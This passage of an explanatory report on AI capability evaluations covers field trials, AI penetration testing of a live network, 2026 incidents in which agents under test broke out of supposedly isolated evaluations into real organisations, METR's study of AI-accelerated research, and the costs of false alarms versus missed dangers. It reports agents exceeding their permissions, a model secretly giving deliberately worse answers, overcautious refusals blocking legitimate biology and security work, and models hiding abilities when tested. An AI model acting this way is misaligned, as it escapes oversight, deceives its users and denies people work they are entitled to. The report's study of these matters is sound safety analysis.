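The same problem would affect a trial of whether AI has doubled the speed of research at an AI company. The employees who gain most from AI would be the least willing to give it up, and the company would lose the most by asking them to. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option stops people from choosing which tasks to submit, but it makes them more likely to refuse to take part and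 requires more participants. METR's later study of Anthropic used the company's internal data instead.

### AI agents and professionals on a live network

A field trial can also compare AI agents with people instead of measuring how much AI helps people. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, using a university's working network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses, and gave several AI agents the same job. One was their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs others that work in parallel. The professionals and agents scored points based on how serious each weakness was and how much skill it took to find and exploit.

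| Entrant | Score on the live network | Reports that were valid | Success on a set of security puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | 100% | |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 95.2 | 82% | |
| Median professional | 59 | | |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 55% | 48.6% |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 57% | 35% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 19.4 | 80% | 45.9% |

The best version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. For thresholds, the comparison between ARTEMIS and CyAgent when both ran on GPT-5 is more important. They scored almost the same on the puzzles, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much on the live network because it could keep track of a large job for many hours, while CyAgent stopped in under two. An evaluator who relied on the puzzles would have thought that the choice of agent software hardly mattered. Messy work can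 therefore reveal strengths as well as weaknesses that a clean test misses.

ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found through a graphical interface. It also reported a successful login when the system had only sent it back to the login page. But it exploited an old server that people gave up on because their browsers would not open it.

Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each one with at least one level of hint. Its main difficulty was noticing where to look, and an experienced human partner could help with that.

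Getting past defenders was easier than in a real intrusion because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. Participants had only ten hours, while a professional test usually takes one to two weeks. Ten people and a few agents are too few for significance tests, so the ranking might change with other entrants. The trial is good evidence that agents could do skilled work on a real network in 2025, but it provides little evidence about whether they could get past defenders who are trying to stop them.

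Keeping the trial safe took a lot of labour. A researcher watched every agent session and could end it at once, and a member of the IT department monitored the network. All testing stayed within the permitted area. A trial with the more capable agents of 2026 would need stronger isolation, which is hard to provide on a network that real people are using.

### Delay, scarce experts and unskilled users

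The wet-lab trial ended on 22 August 2025 and its results came out on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. If time horizons double every four months, they grew about fourfold in that period. Nobody knows whether AI help in the laboratory improves at the same rate, but companies had already replaced the tested models by the time the results came out. The researchers had also added two newer models that were released during the trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such trials are difficult to do well and can take months to plan and run.

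Experienced participants are scarce and expensive. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study lawyers but had to settle for law students. This is a problem for misuse thresholds because skilled people may gain the most from AI, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about them.

Nobody can recruit real attackers, and no ethics board would approve the real task. Researchers also have to withhold some details of their methods, because a full description of a realistic trial could help someone carry out the dangerous version. This makes the results harder for outsiders to judge. One interviewee complained that a developer's summary often omits even whether participants had a day or a week.

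Participants may also get less out of the AI than a determined attacker would. In the wet-lab trial, their use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Heavier users did no better, so urging people to use the AI more might not help. Months of practice might help, but four hours of training can't replace them.

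Some of this comes from confusion about which question the trial is meant to answer: how much ordinary people can do with an AI today, or how much they could do a few years after its release, once they have learned to use it well. A developer about to publish a model's weights needs to answer the second question, because it can never withdraw the model afterward. A trial for that purpose should recruit people already skilled with AI, or train participants for much longer.

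### Whether to require a trial before lowering an alarm

Suppose a model has passed the written biology tests and its developer has added safeguards, but the developer believes that novices couldn't use the model's advice in a laboratory. There is a good case for keeping the safeguards until a trial supports that belief, because until then it is a guess, and even informed guesses can be far off. In the wet-lab trial, specialists expected more than four times as many novices to finish with AI as actually did.

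The main objection is that such a requirement could make a false alarm permanent. Ruling out a doubling would take about 720 novices and up to 112,000 hours of laboratory time, and newer models would be on sale before anyone had analysed the data. Meanwhile, legitimate biologists would keep running into the safeguards. Developers can partly address this because a trial's results can stay useful after newer models replace the one tested. If people gain little from a strong model with its safeguards removed, they probably gain little from a weaker one too, so a developer can test its strongest model and apply the result to the cheaper models it sells more widely. Researchers can also pool several smaller trials that use the same tasks and outcome measures. Neither approach helps with a model stronger than any that people have tried in a laboratory.

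Waiting for a trial before *adding* safeguards is much harder to defend. It would leave a possibly dangerous model unprotected for most of a year, and an underpowered trial might then find nothing. Epoch AI judged that existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, and that answering the sceptics would probably take physical trials. But it still thought Anthropic was largely justified in turning on its stronger safeguards before such trials, because the tests had made the danger plausible.

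Test results can be enough to justify adding safeguards, but removing them requires a field trial in which the whole range of plausible effects falls below a limit the developer published beforehand. Running the trial first matters even more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

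## Checking adjusted estimates against the events of 2026

A field trial can take most of a year, but real events also test a discount. Dividing a model's horizon by ten means predicting that the model will usually fail at work it could do according to its raw score. In 2026, agents under test broke into real organisations, and METR measured how fast research was speeding up at Anthropic. Neither was designed to test a discount, but both can be compared with predictions based on adjusted and unadjusted scores.

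### Predictions that an event can contradict

To check a discount, an evaluator works out how likely an event would be if the discount were right, and how likely if the raw score were right. The event favours the estimate that gave it the higher probability, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Suppose ten agents with the 16-hour horizon from earlier examples attempt ten unrelated four-hour tasks, and six succeed:

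| Estimate | Predicted success rate | Chance of at least one success | Chance of exactly six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 77% | Over 99.9% | 12% |
| Divide by 3 | 56% | Over 99.9% | 24% |
| Divide by 10 | 31% | 98% | 4% |

Six successes are twice as likely with a threefold discount as with no discount, and about six times as likely as with a tenfold discount. The evaluator would learn almost nothing from a news report that some agent had succeeded, because at least one success was nearly certain under all three estimates.

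A check against the events of 2026 is weaker than it would be if people had written their predictions down in 2025, because anyone who reconstructs a prediction afterward can pick the version that fits what happened.

### Break-ins by agents under test

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked. A separate breach on 19 July reached OpenAI's own infrastructure during another evaluation, according to a link posted in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026).

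At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Code from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. AISI, the British institute that created the 32-step network attack test, also gave some agents access to the live internet and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

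These events refute the strong claim that real networks are too messy for agents that do well on test ranges to get into any of them. They hardly affect the weaker claim that agents succeed less often on real networks. On the five-step pathway used earlier, a tenfold discount lowered a lone agent's chance of success from 27% to 0.3%. Even at 0.3%, an agent making 1,200 independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, so neither figure describes that attack, but a single break-in isn't enough to show which estimate is more accurate.

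Calculating a success rate requires a count of attempts. Three organisations breached in 30 runs would be a rate of 10%, and three in 3,000 would be 0.1%. Failed attempts rarely make the news, so public incidents overstate how often agents succeed. Some successes also take time to become known. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't conclude until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out.

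AISI's figures do include the total number of runs. Agents exceeded their permissions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, with a 95% range of about 4% to 15%. This rate counts runs rather than the 19 actions because the actions weren't all independent, with about two per affected run on average. But the rate depends on the agents' inclination to exceed their permissions as well as their ability. If they tried in only 12 runs and succeeded in 10, their success rate when they tried would be 83%, but if they tried in 100 runs, it would be 10%. A criminal would instruct the agent to attack, so the 8% can't be used as a discounted estimate of what the agent could do for a criminal.

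The test conditions also limit the comparison. Evaluators sometimes switched off a model's safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring what the model can do but overstates what an ordinary user could get from the released product. Some targets had weak defences, so the break-ins, like the results from AISI's undefended range, show little about well-defended networks.

A discount that changes the answer from yes to no is now hard to defend when the threshold is whether a model can get into a real organisation at all. Other thresholds require a certain success rate against defended networks. The incidents don't provide a basis for a discount of any size on those, so the undiscounted score should still stand.

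### METR's measurement of research at Anthropic

The evidence on AI research is richer, but outsiders can see less of it. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied internal test scores, training records and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay puts the new rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Under Naam's rule, a five-point gain doubles a model's 80% time horizon. If that rule holds and Anthropic's points are the same size as Epoch's, the horizon's doubling time fell from four months to two.

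The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and that most of those versions fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgement that progress had roughly doubled also drew on evidence it couldn't publish, and its team didn't fully agree.

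METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own models. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had not agreed on a figure.

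Other measures of AI's contribution are harder to interpret. The Indian Express reports that staff in informal polls said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the developers in its own trial had badly misjudged how much time AI saved them.

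Kwa (2026) tried to estimate researchers' productivity from the amount of code they produce. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, but in each of the economic models he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. The maintainers in METR's code review rejected some AI-written changes for being too wordy, so the result is probably too high. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling, and only Claude has checked his mathematics.

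### Other explanations for the acceleration

Discounted estimates of AI's effect on AI research were small. According to thezvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. METR's result counts against those forecasts only if AI caused the faster progress, and several people have proposed other causes.

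Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. Their finding is compatible with METR's. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computing power, but a company can also spend more on researchers, data and computing power for experiments. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another ranked it in the top two.

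A second explanation is that Anthropic went through the same change as OpenAI, but later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first change, so nostalgebraist asks why the second needs a different cause.

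That objection is serious because Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high. A late start could explain why Anthropic sped up in 2025, but it doesn't explain why staff now report doing so many more experiments. METR thinks AI's share grew over the year, which is consistent with training methods having started the acceleration and AI sustaining it.

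The shape of the trend is also uncertain. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that it could fit a one-off jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, followed by progress about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. If so, part of the measured doubling is a single gain that won't repeat every year. thezvi replies that including the newest internal models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes the data look like more than a jump alone. But dprkay's version already includes faster progress after the jump, so this reply doesn't rule it out.

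Outsiders can't choose confidently between these accounts because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's roughly 100-page report. One quoted Anthropic researcher preferred an explanation that appears in the public version only as a redacted factor other than AI, so outsiders can't assess it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible and contrasts it with OpenAI's published success rates. McCandlish's concern is a reasonable argument for withholding training methods, but a less convincing one for withholding the overall reasoning behind the 80% figure, which METR could perhaps have described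 in general terms.

### How agents that often fail can double the pace

OpenAI's data seem to contradict METR's finding. They suggest that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The table shows what different discounts would have predicted for the company's longer tasks, using a model with a 16-hour horizon and taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths:

| Estimate | Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks |
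|---|---|---|
| No discount | 82% | 71% |
| Divide by 3 | 64% | 49% |
| Divide by 10 | 38% | 25% |
| Divide by 33 | 18% | 11% |
| OpenAI's agents, October 2026 | 46% | 35% |

The undiscounted score was much too high, and dividing it by 33 gave a result that was much too low. A divisor of six or seven fits both columns, though the right divisor would be larger if OpenAI's agents had a measured horizon above 16 hours. So for agents working alone, a discount would have improved the prediction.

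The 80% horizon would have been a poor guide to how much the agents sped up research. Suppose a researcher has a three-hour task and spends 20 minutes explaining it to an agent and checking the result. The agent succeeds 46% of the time, and when it fails the researcher does the whole task. The task then takes the researcher about 117 minutes on average instead of 180, which is about one and a half times as fast, even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds. The agent would save time at any success rate above 11%. An 80% horizon is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent is worth using when a person checks the work and a failure wastes little time.

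People also keep the parts that agents do badly, such as choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America gives this as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply. Suppose researchers spend 60% of their time implementing ideas and 40% deciding what to try and what the results mean. If agents make the implementation eight times as fast and contribute nothing to the decisions, the research overall goes about 2.1 times as fast. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas.

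METR was told that most of the acceleration came from this kind of assistance, and that there were signs fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In the example, if people still did all the deciding, even instant implementation would speed the work up only 2.5 times, and further gains would require agents with better judgement. METR saw no major bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, but said its view had changed several times as it learned more. Faster research doesn't guarantee equally fast progress, because a quickly written experiment may still have to wait for a training run.

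In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field and causing a catastrophe, partly because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. But it objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic had also relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". Six months later, METR concluded that AI was greatly accelerating research without having automated it.

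### Whether Anthropic had reached its threshold

The estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose during the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Where it appeared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| August | The private version | Just below twice as fast, though "it seems plausible we do exceed this" |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic's account of the model's tests) | At least 1.5 times as fast |
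| November | METR's assessment | About twice as fast, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times |

Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private August report. Calling that "less than two" was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR concludes in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

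Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats the threshold as already crossed. She had no part in METR's assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. She also notes that Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Her reading is plausible but not established. Anthropic's threshold compares the current pace with the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, and METR's baseline may have been a slow period. If the company's fastest earlier pace was 20% above METR's baseline, METR's factor of 2 becomes 1.7. The public evidence is consistent with a pace somewhat below the threshold or well above it. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood relative to its own policy.

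A discount on autonomous work can't settle the dispute, because it concerns only whether AI could run the research without people. When a threshold is about the pace of research, developers should measure that pace and use success rates only to help explain it.

### What to record before the next test

A proper test of a discount needs predictions with dates, and a count of everything that happened. Developers and evaluators could keep a record like this:

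| Entry | Network intrusion | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Event to predict | An agent gains access to a stated kind of network | Growth in a fixed capability index over the next year |
| Competing predictions | Success rates with and without the discount | Growth with and without a contribution from AI |
| What to count | Every attempt, including failures | Every model, including unreleased ones |
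| Conditions to note | Safeguards, defences and human help | Staff, spending, computing power and training methods |
| Who judges the result | Someone outside the developer | Someone outside the developer |

An evaluator would need a record of only roughly 22 to 28 independent attempts, on average, to distinguish a true success rate of 56% from a predicted 31% or 77% with odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the right figure. Attempts by agents that share information provide less evidence, so 700 agents cooperating on one target may amount to little more than a single attempt.

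Secrecy needn't prevent this. Anthropic has already given METR forecasts of how a future model would score. It could give such forecasts to an outside evaluator before training ends and publish them after the model's release, when they would help competitors less.

The competing explanations of Anthropic's acceleration also imply different outcomes for 2027. If the company simply adopted reasoning training late, its index should keep rising at about the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is increasingly responsible for the acceleration, the rate should rise again as the models improve, and so should OpenAI's, unless something else holds it back. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude will be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, as quoted by thezvi. To test this, someone outside Anthropic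 would have to define "leading" beforehand and check a sample of the projects.

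## Weighing false alarms against missed dangers

Better records of predictions would reduce uncertainty about what a model can do, but a developer has to decide on safeguards while some uncertainty remains. How sure the developer needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a false alarm would cause a few weeks' delay and a missed danger could kill thousands of people, safeguards make sense even when the danger is unlikely.

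### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Applying safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving them off has an expected cost of p × C_missed, where C_missed is the cost of a missed danger. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

The cutoff depends only on how bad a missed danger is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the developer should act when the probability of danger is above 50%. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 10%, and at 99 times it is 1%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same formula for a medical decision, whether to offer a donor kidney outside the usual order. There, a missed case is half as bad as a false positive, so the cutoff is two thirds.

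The rule assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm. If they prevent only a share e, the cutoff becomes C_false / (C_false + e × C_missed). If C_missed is nine times C_false and safeguards prevent half the harm, the cutoff rises from 10% to 18%. Safeguards also inconvenience legitimate users when the model is dangerous, so C_missed should be the harm minus that inconvenience.

Safeguards that rarely fail are hard to evaluate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a developer learns when testers try and fail to get harmful answers from a model. Suppose they try 520 prompts, the size of a standard set, and none gets a harmful answer. If bad safeguards would fail on one prompt in 100 and good ones on one in 200, this clean result cuts the odds that the safeguards are bad about 14-fold. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, it cuts the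 odds by less than a quarter. A developer who needs protection against rare but catastrophic failures therefore can't rely on a clean result from 520 prompts.

### A worked example

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and a clean test catches 95% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 95 dangerous models and 270 safe ones, so a flagged model is about 26% likely to be dangerous. Applying safeguards to flagged models is justified if a missed danger is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

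A model that passes is still about 0.8% likely to be dangerous. If a missed danger is more than 126 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should apply safeguards even to models that pass. The test result changes the decision only when a missed danger is between about three and 126 times as bad as a false alarm.

The 10% prior chance that a model is dangerous has to come from evidence other than the test, such as the record of earlier models. If it were 2%, a flagged model would be only 6% likely to be dangerous, and safeguards would be justified only if a missed danger did more than about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

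How often a test wrongly flags safe models matters as much as how often it catches dangerous ones. Kaur points out, for attacks on safeguards, that a method that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about whether a given model is safe. Similarly, if a developer reports only that a test catches 95% of dangerous models, readers can't tell how strongly a flag suggests danger.

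A messiness discount raises the score that counts as dangerous, which reduces false alarms but increases missed dangers. If the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width, a discount that cuts the share of safe models wrongly flagged from 30% to 10% also cuts the share of dangerous models caught from 95% to about 81%. A messier test can do better if it separates the two groups more clearly. The last row assumes that such a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

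| Method | Dangerous models missed, per 1,000 models | Safe models flagged, per 1,000 models | Chance of danger if flagged | Chance of danger if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test | 5 | 270 | 26% | 0.8% |
| Clean test with a discount | 19 | 90 | 47% | 2.3% |
| Messier test | 10 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |

Compared with the clean test, the discount avoids 180 false alarms but misses 14 additional dangerous models, so it is worth using only if a missed danger is less than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. The messier test avoids as many false alarms and misses only five additional dangerous models, so it beats the clean test as long as a missed danger is less than 36 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, the clean test is the best of the three, despite its 270 false alarms.

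### What false alarms cost

Most of the evidence on the harm a false alarm would do comes from safeguards on models that their developers consider dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, showed that it could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Complaints about that model's refusals therefore show what legitimate users lose when safeguards are on, but not that the alarm was false. Users would lose the same things if the model were safe.

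Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. When its safety filter detected one, a less capable model answered instead. The question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected similar complaints in July, including one from a physician who asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research.

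Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports much higher rates from two outside testers:

| Requests to Fable 5 | Share refused or passed to a weaker model |
|---|---|
| All sessions, according to Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's mix of economically useful tasks | About 8% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

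These figures can all be right. If 4% of sessions concern biology or security and the safeguards catch every one, the average across all sessions is only 4%, but a biologist can hardly use the model.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), the broadest measurement, tested 19 models on 141 protein design prompts in sets of three. The prompts in each set requested the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous microbe, and one from a tightly regulated microbe or toxin. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero to about 95%.

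Models that refused more often weren't always better at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest gap between its refusal rates on the riskiest and the harmless prompts, 79 percentage points, but ranked seventh in overall refusals. The gap was 65% smaller in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier versions. The newer model refused more harmless prompts but was no better at catching the riskiest ones. These results are a guide to how well models tell the prompts apart, but they don't measure how much harm the refusals prevented, because even the riskiest prompts had a legitimate research purpose and AI judges classified the answers.

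A refusal also does more damage when an AI agent is running a whole project. Weidener and colleagues note that it stops the work instead of making one answer worse. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of refusal, the project stops about 40% of the time.

The best figures on how often models refuse network defenders come from older models. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues studied 2,390 requests from a contest in which students protect live systems from professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting answers too vague to use as refusals. The rate was 34% for analysing malicious software and 44% for hardening systems against attack. Saying that the work was authorised made refusal more likely, perhaps because attackers say that too. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers avoid these refusals by using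 models without safeguards. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and the GTG-1002 group chose Claude and worked around its safeguards.

These studies count refusals but don't measure the resulting harm, which is very small when someone gets an answer from another model a minute later. But Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. If safeguards slow the response to an epidemic, a false alarm can lead to deaths, as a missed danger can. OpenAI's executives have reportedly been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers.

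The other costs are less well documented:

- **Delay.** Anthropic estimates that waiting for better biology safeguards would have held Fable 5 back by "weeks or months". That is a company's estimate of a delay that didn't happen. In an actual withdrawal, Anthropic disabled the model after a US export-control order on 12 June, and some users had it back by 1 July.
- **Diverted safety staff.** Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules, consulting experts and retraining it. This probably took people away from other safety work, but the company's announcement gives no hours.
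- **Rivals gaining ground.** Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that when one company adopts weaker triggers, others face pressure to match it. The direct evidence is thin. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about removing human DNA from patient samples, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave answers that an expert marked at 85%. DeepSeek's cost five cents. This shows that a frustrated biologist can switch, but one question can't show how many do.
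- **Lost credibility.** Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers, without saying so, to people who wanted help training advanced language models. After a backlash, Anthropic switched to openly passing those requests to a weaker model. The complaints show anger, but they don't show that people took later warnings less seriously.

GPT-2 is the usual example of lost credibility. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of this early language model because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have treated the episode as a false alarm ever since, but the delay lasted less than nine months and gave OpenAI time to look for misuse before an irreversible release.

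### What missed dangers cost

Anterola and colleagues estimate the cost of misuse by multiplying the number of attempts per year, their chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI. For computer crime they start from worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised the total by 1% for a year would therefore add about $5 billion. (California's AI safety law sets its line for catastrophe at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, though it counts single incidents rather than a yearly total.)

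They found the evidence on biology too limited to support any such number. The measured harms from false alarms are frequent and mostly small, but the worst missed danger hasn't happened yet, so no one has measured its harm.

Open weights make a missed danger worse because the developer can't recall them and people can strip out the safeguards. Suppose the developer discovers the danger three months after release. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can add safeguards and end the exposure. If the weights are public, people may use the model for another three years, which makes the exposure 13 times as long even if no one removes a safeguard. A missed danger that was ten times as bad as a false alarm would then be 130 times as bad, and the cutoff would fall from about 9% to 0.8%.

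Safeguards also take time to build. Anthropic needed about two months after launch to produce a biology filter that let most harmless questions through. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 1.4-fold in two months, so a developer should start building safeguards when a model's horizon is about 70% of the threshold. If the safeguards take six months, it should start at about 35%. A developer who waits until a model reaches the threshold has to delay the model, release it unprotected, or use a crude filter like Fable 5's first one.

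### The tail-risk argument and its limits

Even a small probability of disaster can justify safeguards. If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a 0.1% chance is enough. Some people go further and conclude that the size of the worst outcome settles the matter, because if a missed danger could kill millions of people, no amount of inconvenience to biologists seems comparable.

Weighting missed dangers more heavily than false alarms can justify any restriction at any probability of danger if the weight has no limit. Suppose someone judges a missed danger to be a million times worse than a false alarm. The safeguards could then come off only if the chance that the model is dangerous were below one in a million, and no realistic test could show that. Starting from a 10% prior, a test that passes 70% of safe models would have to miss fewer than one dangerous model in about 160,000.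 The developer might as well not test, because the safeguards would stay on whatever the result. The same reasoning would justify restricting last year's models, search engines and biology textbooks.

It also considers only one kind of unlikely disaster. In biology, the same work can serve both defence and attack. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. A restriction that delayed a vaccine in a pandemic could lead to a great many deaths. That outcome may be less likely than an attack, but anyone who counts improbable attacks has to count it too.

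The argument becomes usable once a regulator states how much risk is acceptable. Accepting a 0.1% chance that a cleared model is dangerous, for instance, has the same effect as capping the cost ratio at about 1,000. The acceptable level of risk is a judgement about what society will tolerate, so it can't be determined by testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that AI developers mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds instead.

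The harm counted should also be limited to what the model adds. A model that only repeats a textbook explanation adds little, even on a dangerous subject. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that developers measure added risk against different baselines, including their own previous models and their competitors' models. Comparing each model only with the last one leads to the same "boiling frog" problem as in field trials, because small increases in risk can add up unnoticed.

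### Worst-case assumptions and precaution

The best argument against worst-case assumptions is that they lead evaluators to count the same caution repeatedly. An evaluator may assume that the attacker is highly skilled, the model performs as well as it ever has, the attacker can retry freely and nobody notices. If each assumption doubles the estimated risk, a true probability of 2% becomes 32%. The evaluator then compares this inflated estimate with a cutoff that is already low because a missed danger is so harmful. Evaluators should use their best estimate of the probability and apply caution only when setting the cutoff, so that others can tell how much caution the decision contains.

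Critics of AI forecasts add that much of the alarm depends on extrapolation. Marcus compares it to expecting a baby that doubles its weight in a few months to keep doubling until it leaves for college. Witkin argues that experts can accept a flawed benchmark when it lends rigour to something they already believe. These objections apply most directly to the lead-time calculation above, which assumes steady growth. If progress slows, a developer who started early will have built safeguards too soon. That is a minor drawback if the developer only builds them, but a larger one if the developer also switches them on.

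Defenders of precaution reply that waiting for a reliable estimate is itself a decision that favours release. Bengio and colleagues say that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so waiting for conclusive evidence will usually mean acting late. They add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. In the worked example, if models hid their abilities often enough to cut the catch rate from 95% to 70%, the chance that a passing model is dangerous would rise from 0.8% to 4.5%.

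That is a strong case for acting before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't establish which measures to take. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and their "evidence dilemma" includes the risk of acting too early. Their account fits best with safeguards that a developer can apply quickly and remove when better evidence arrives, and gives much less support to a permanent ban based on a guess.

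### Graded safeguards

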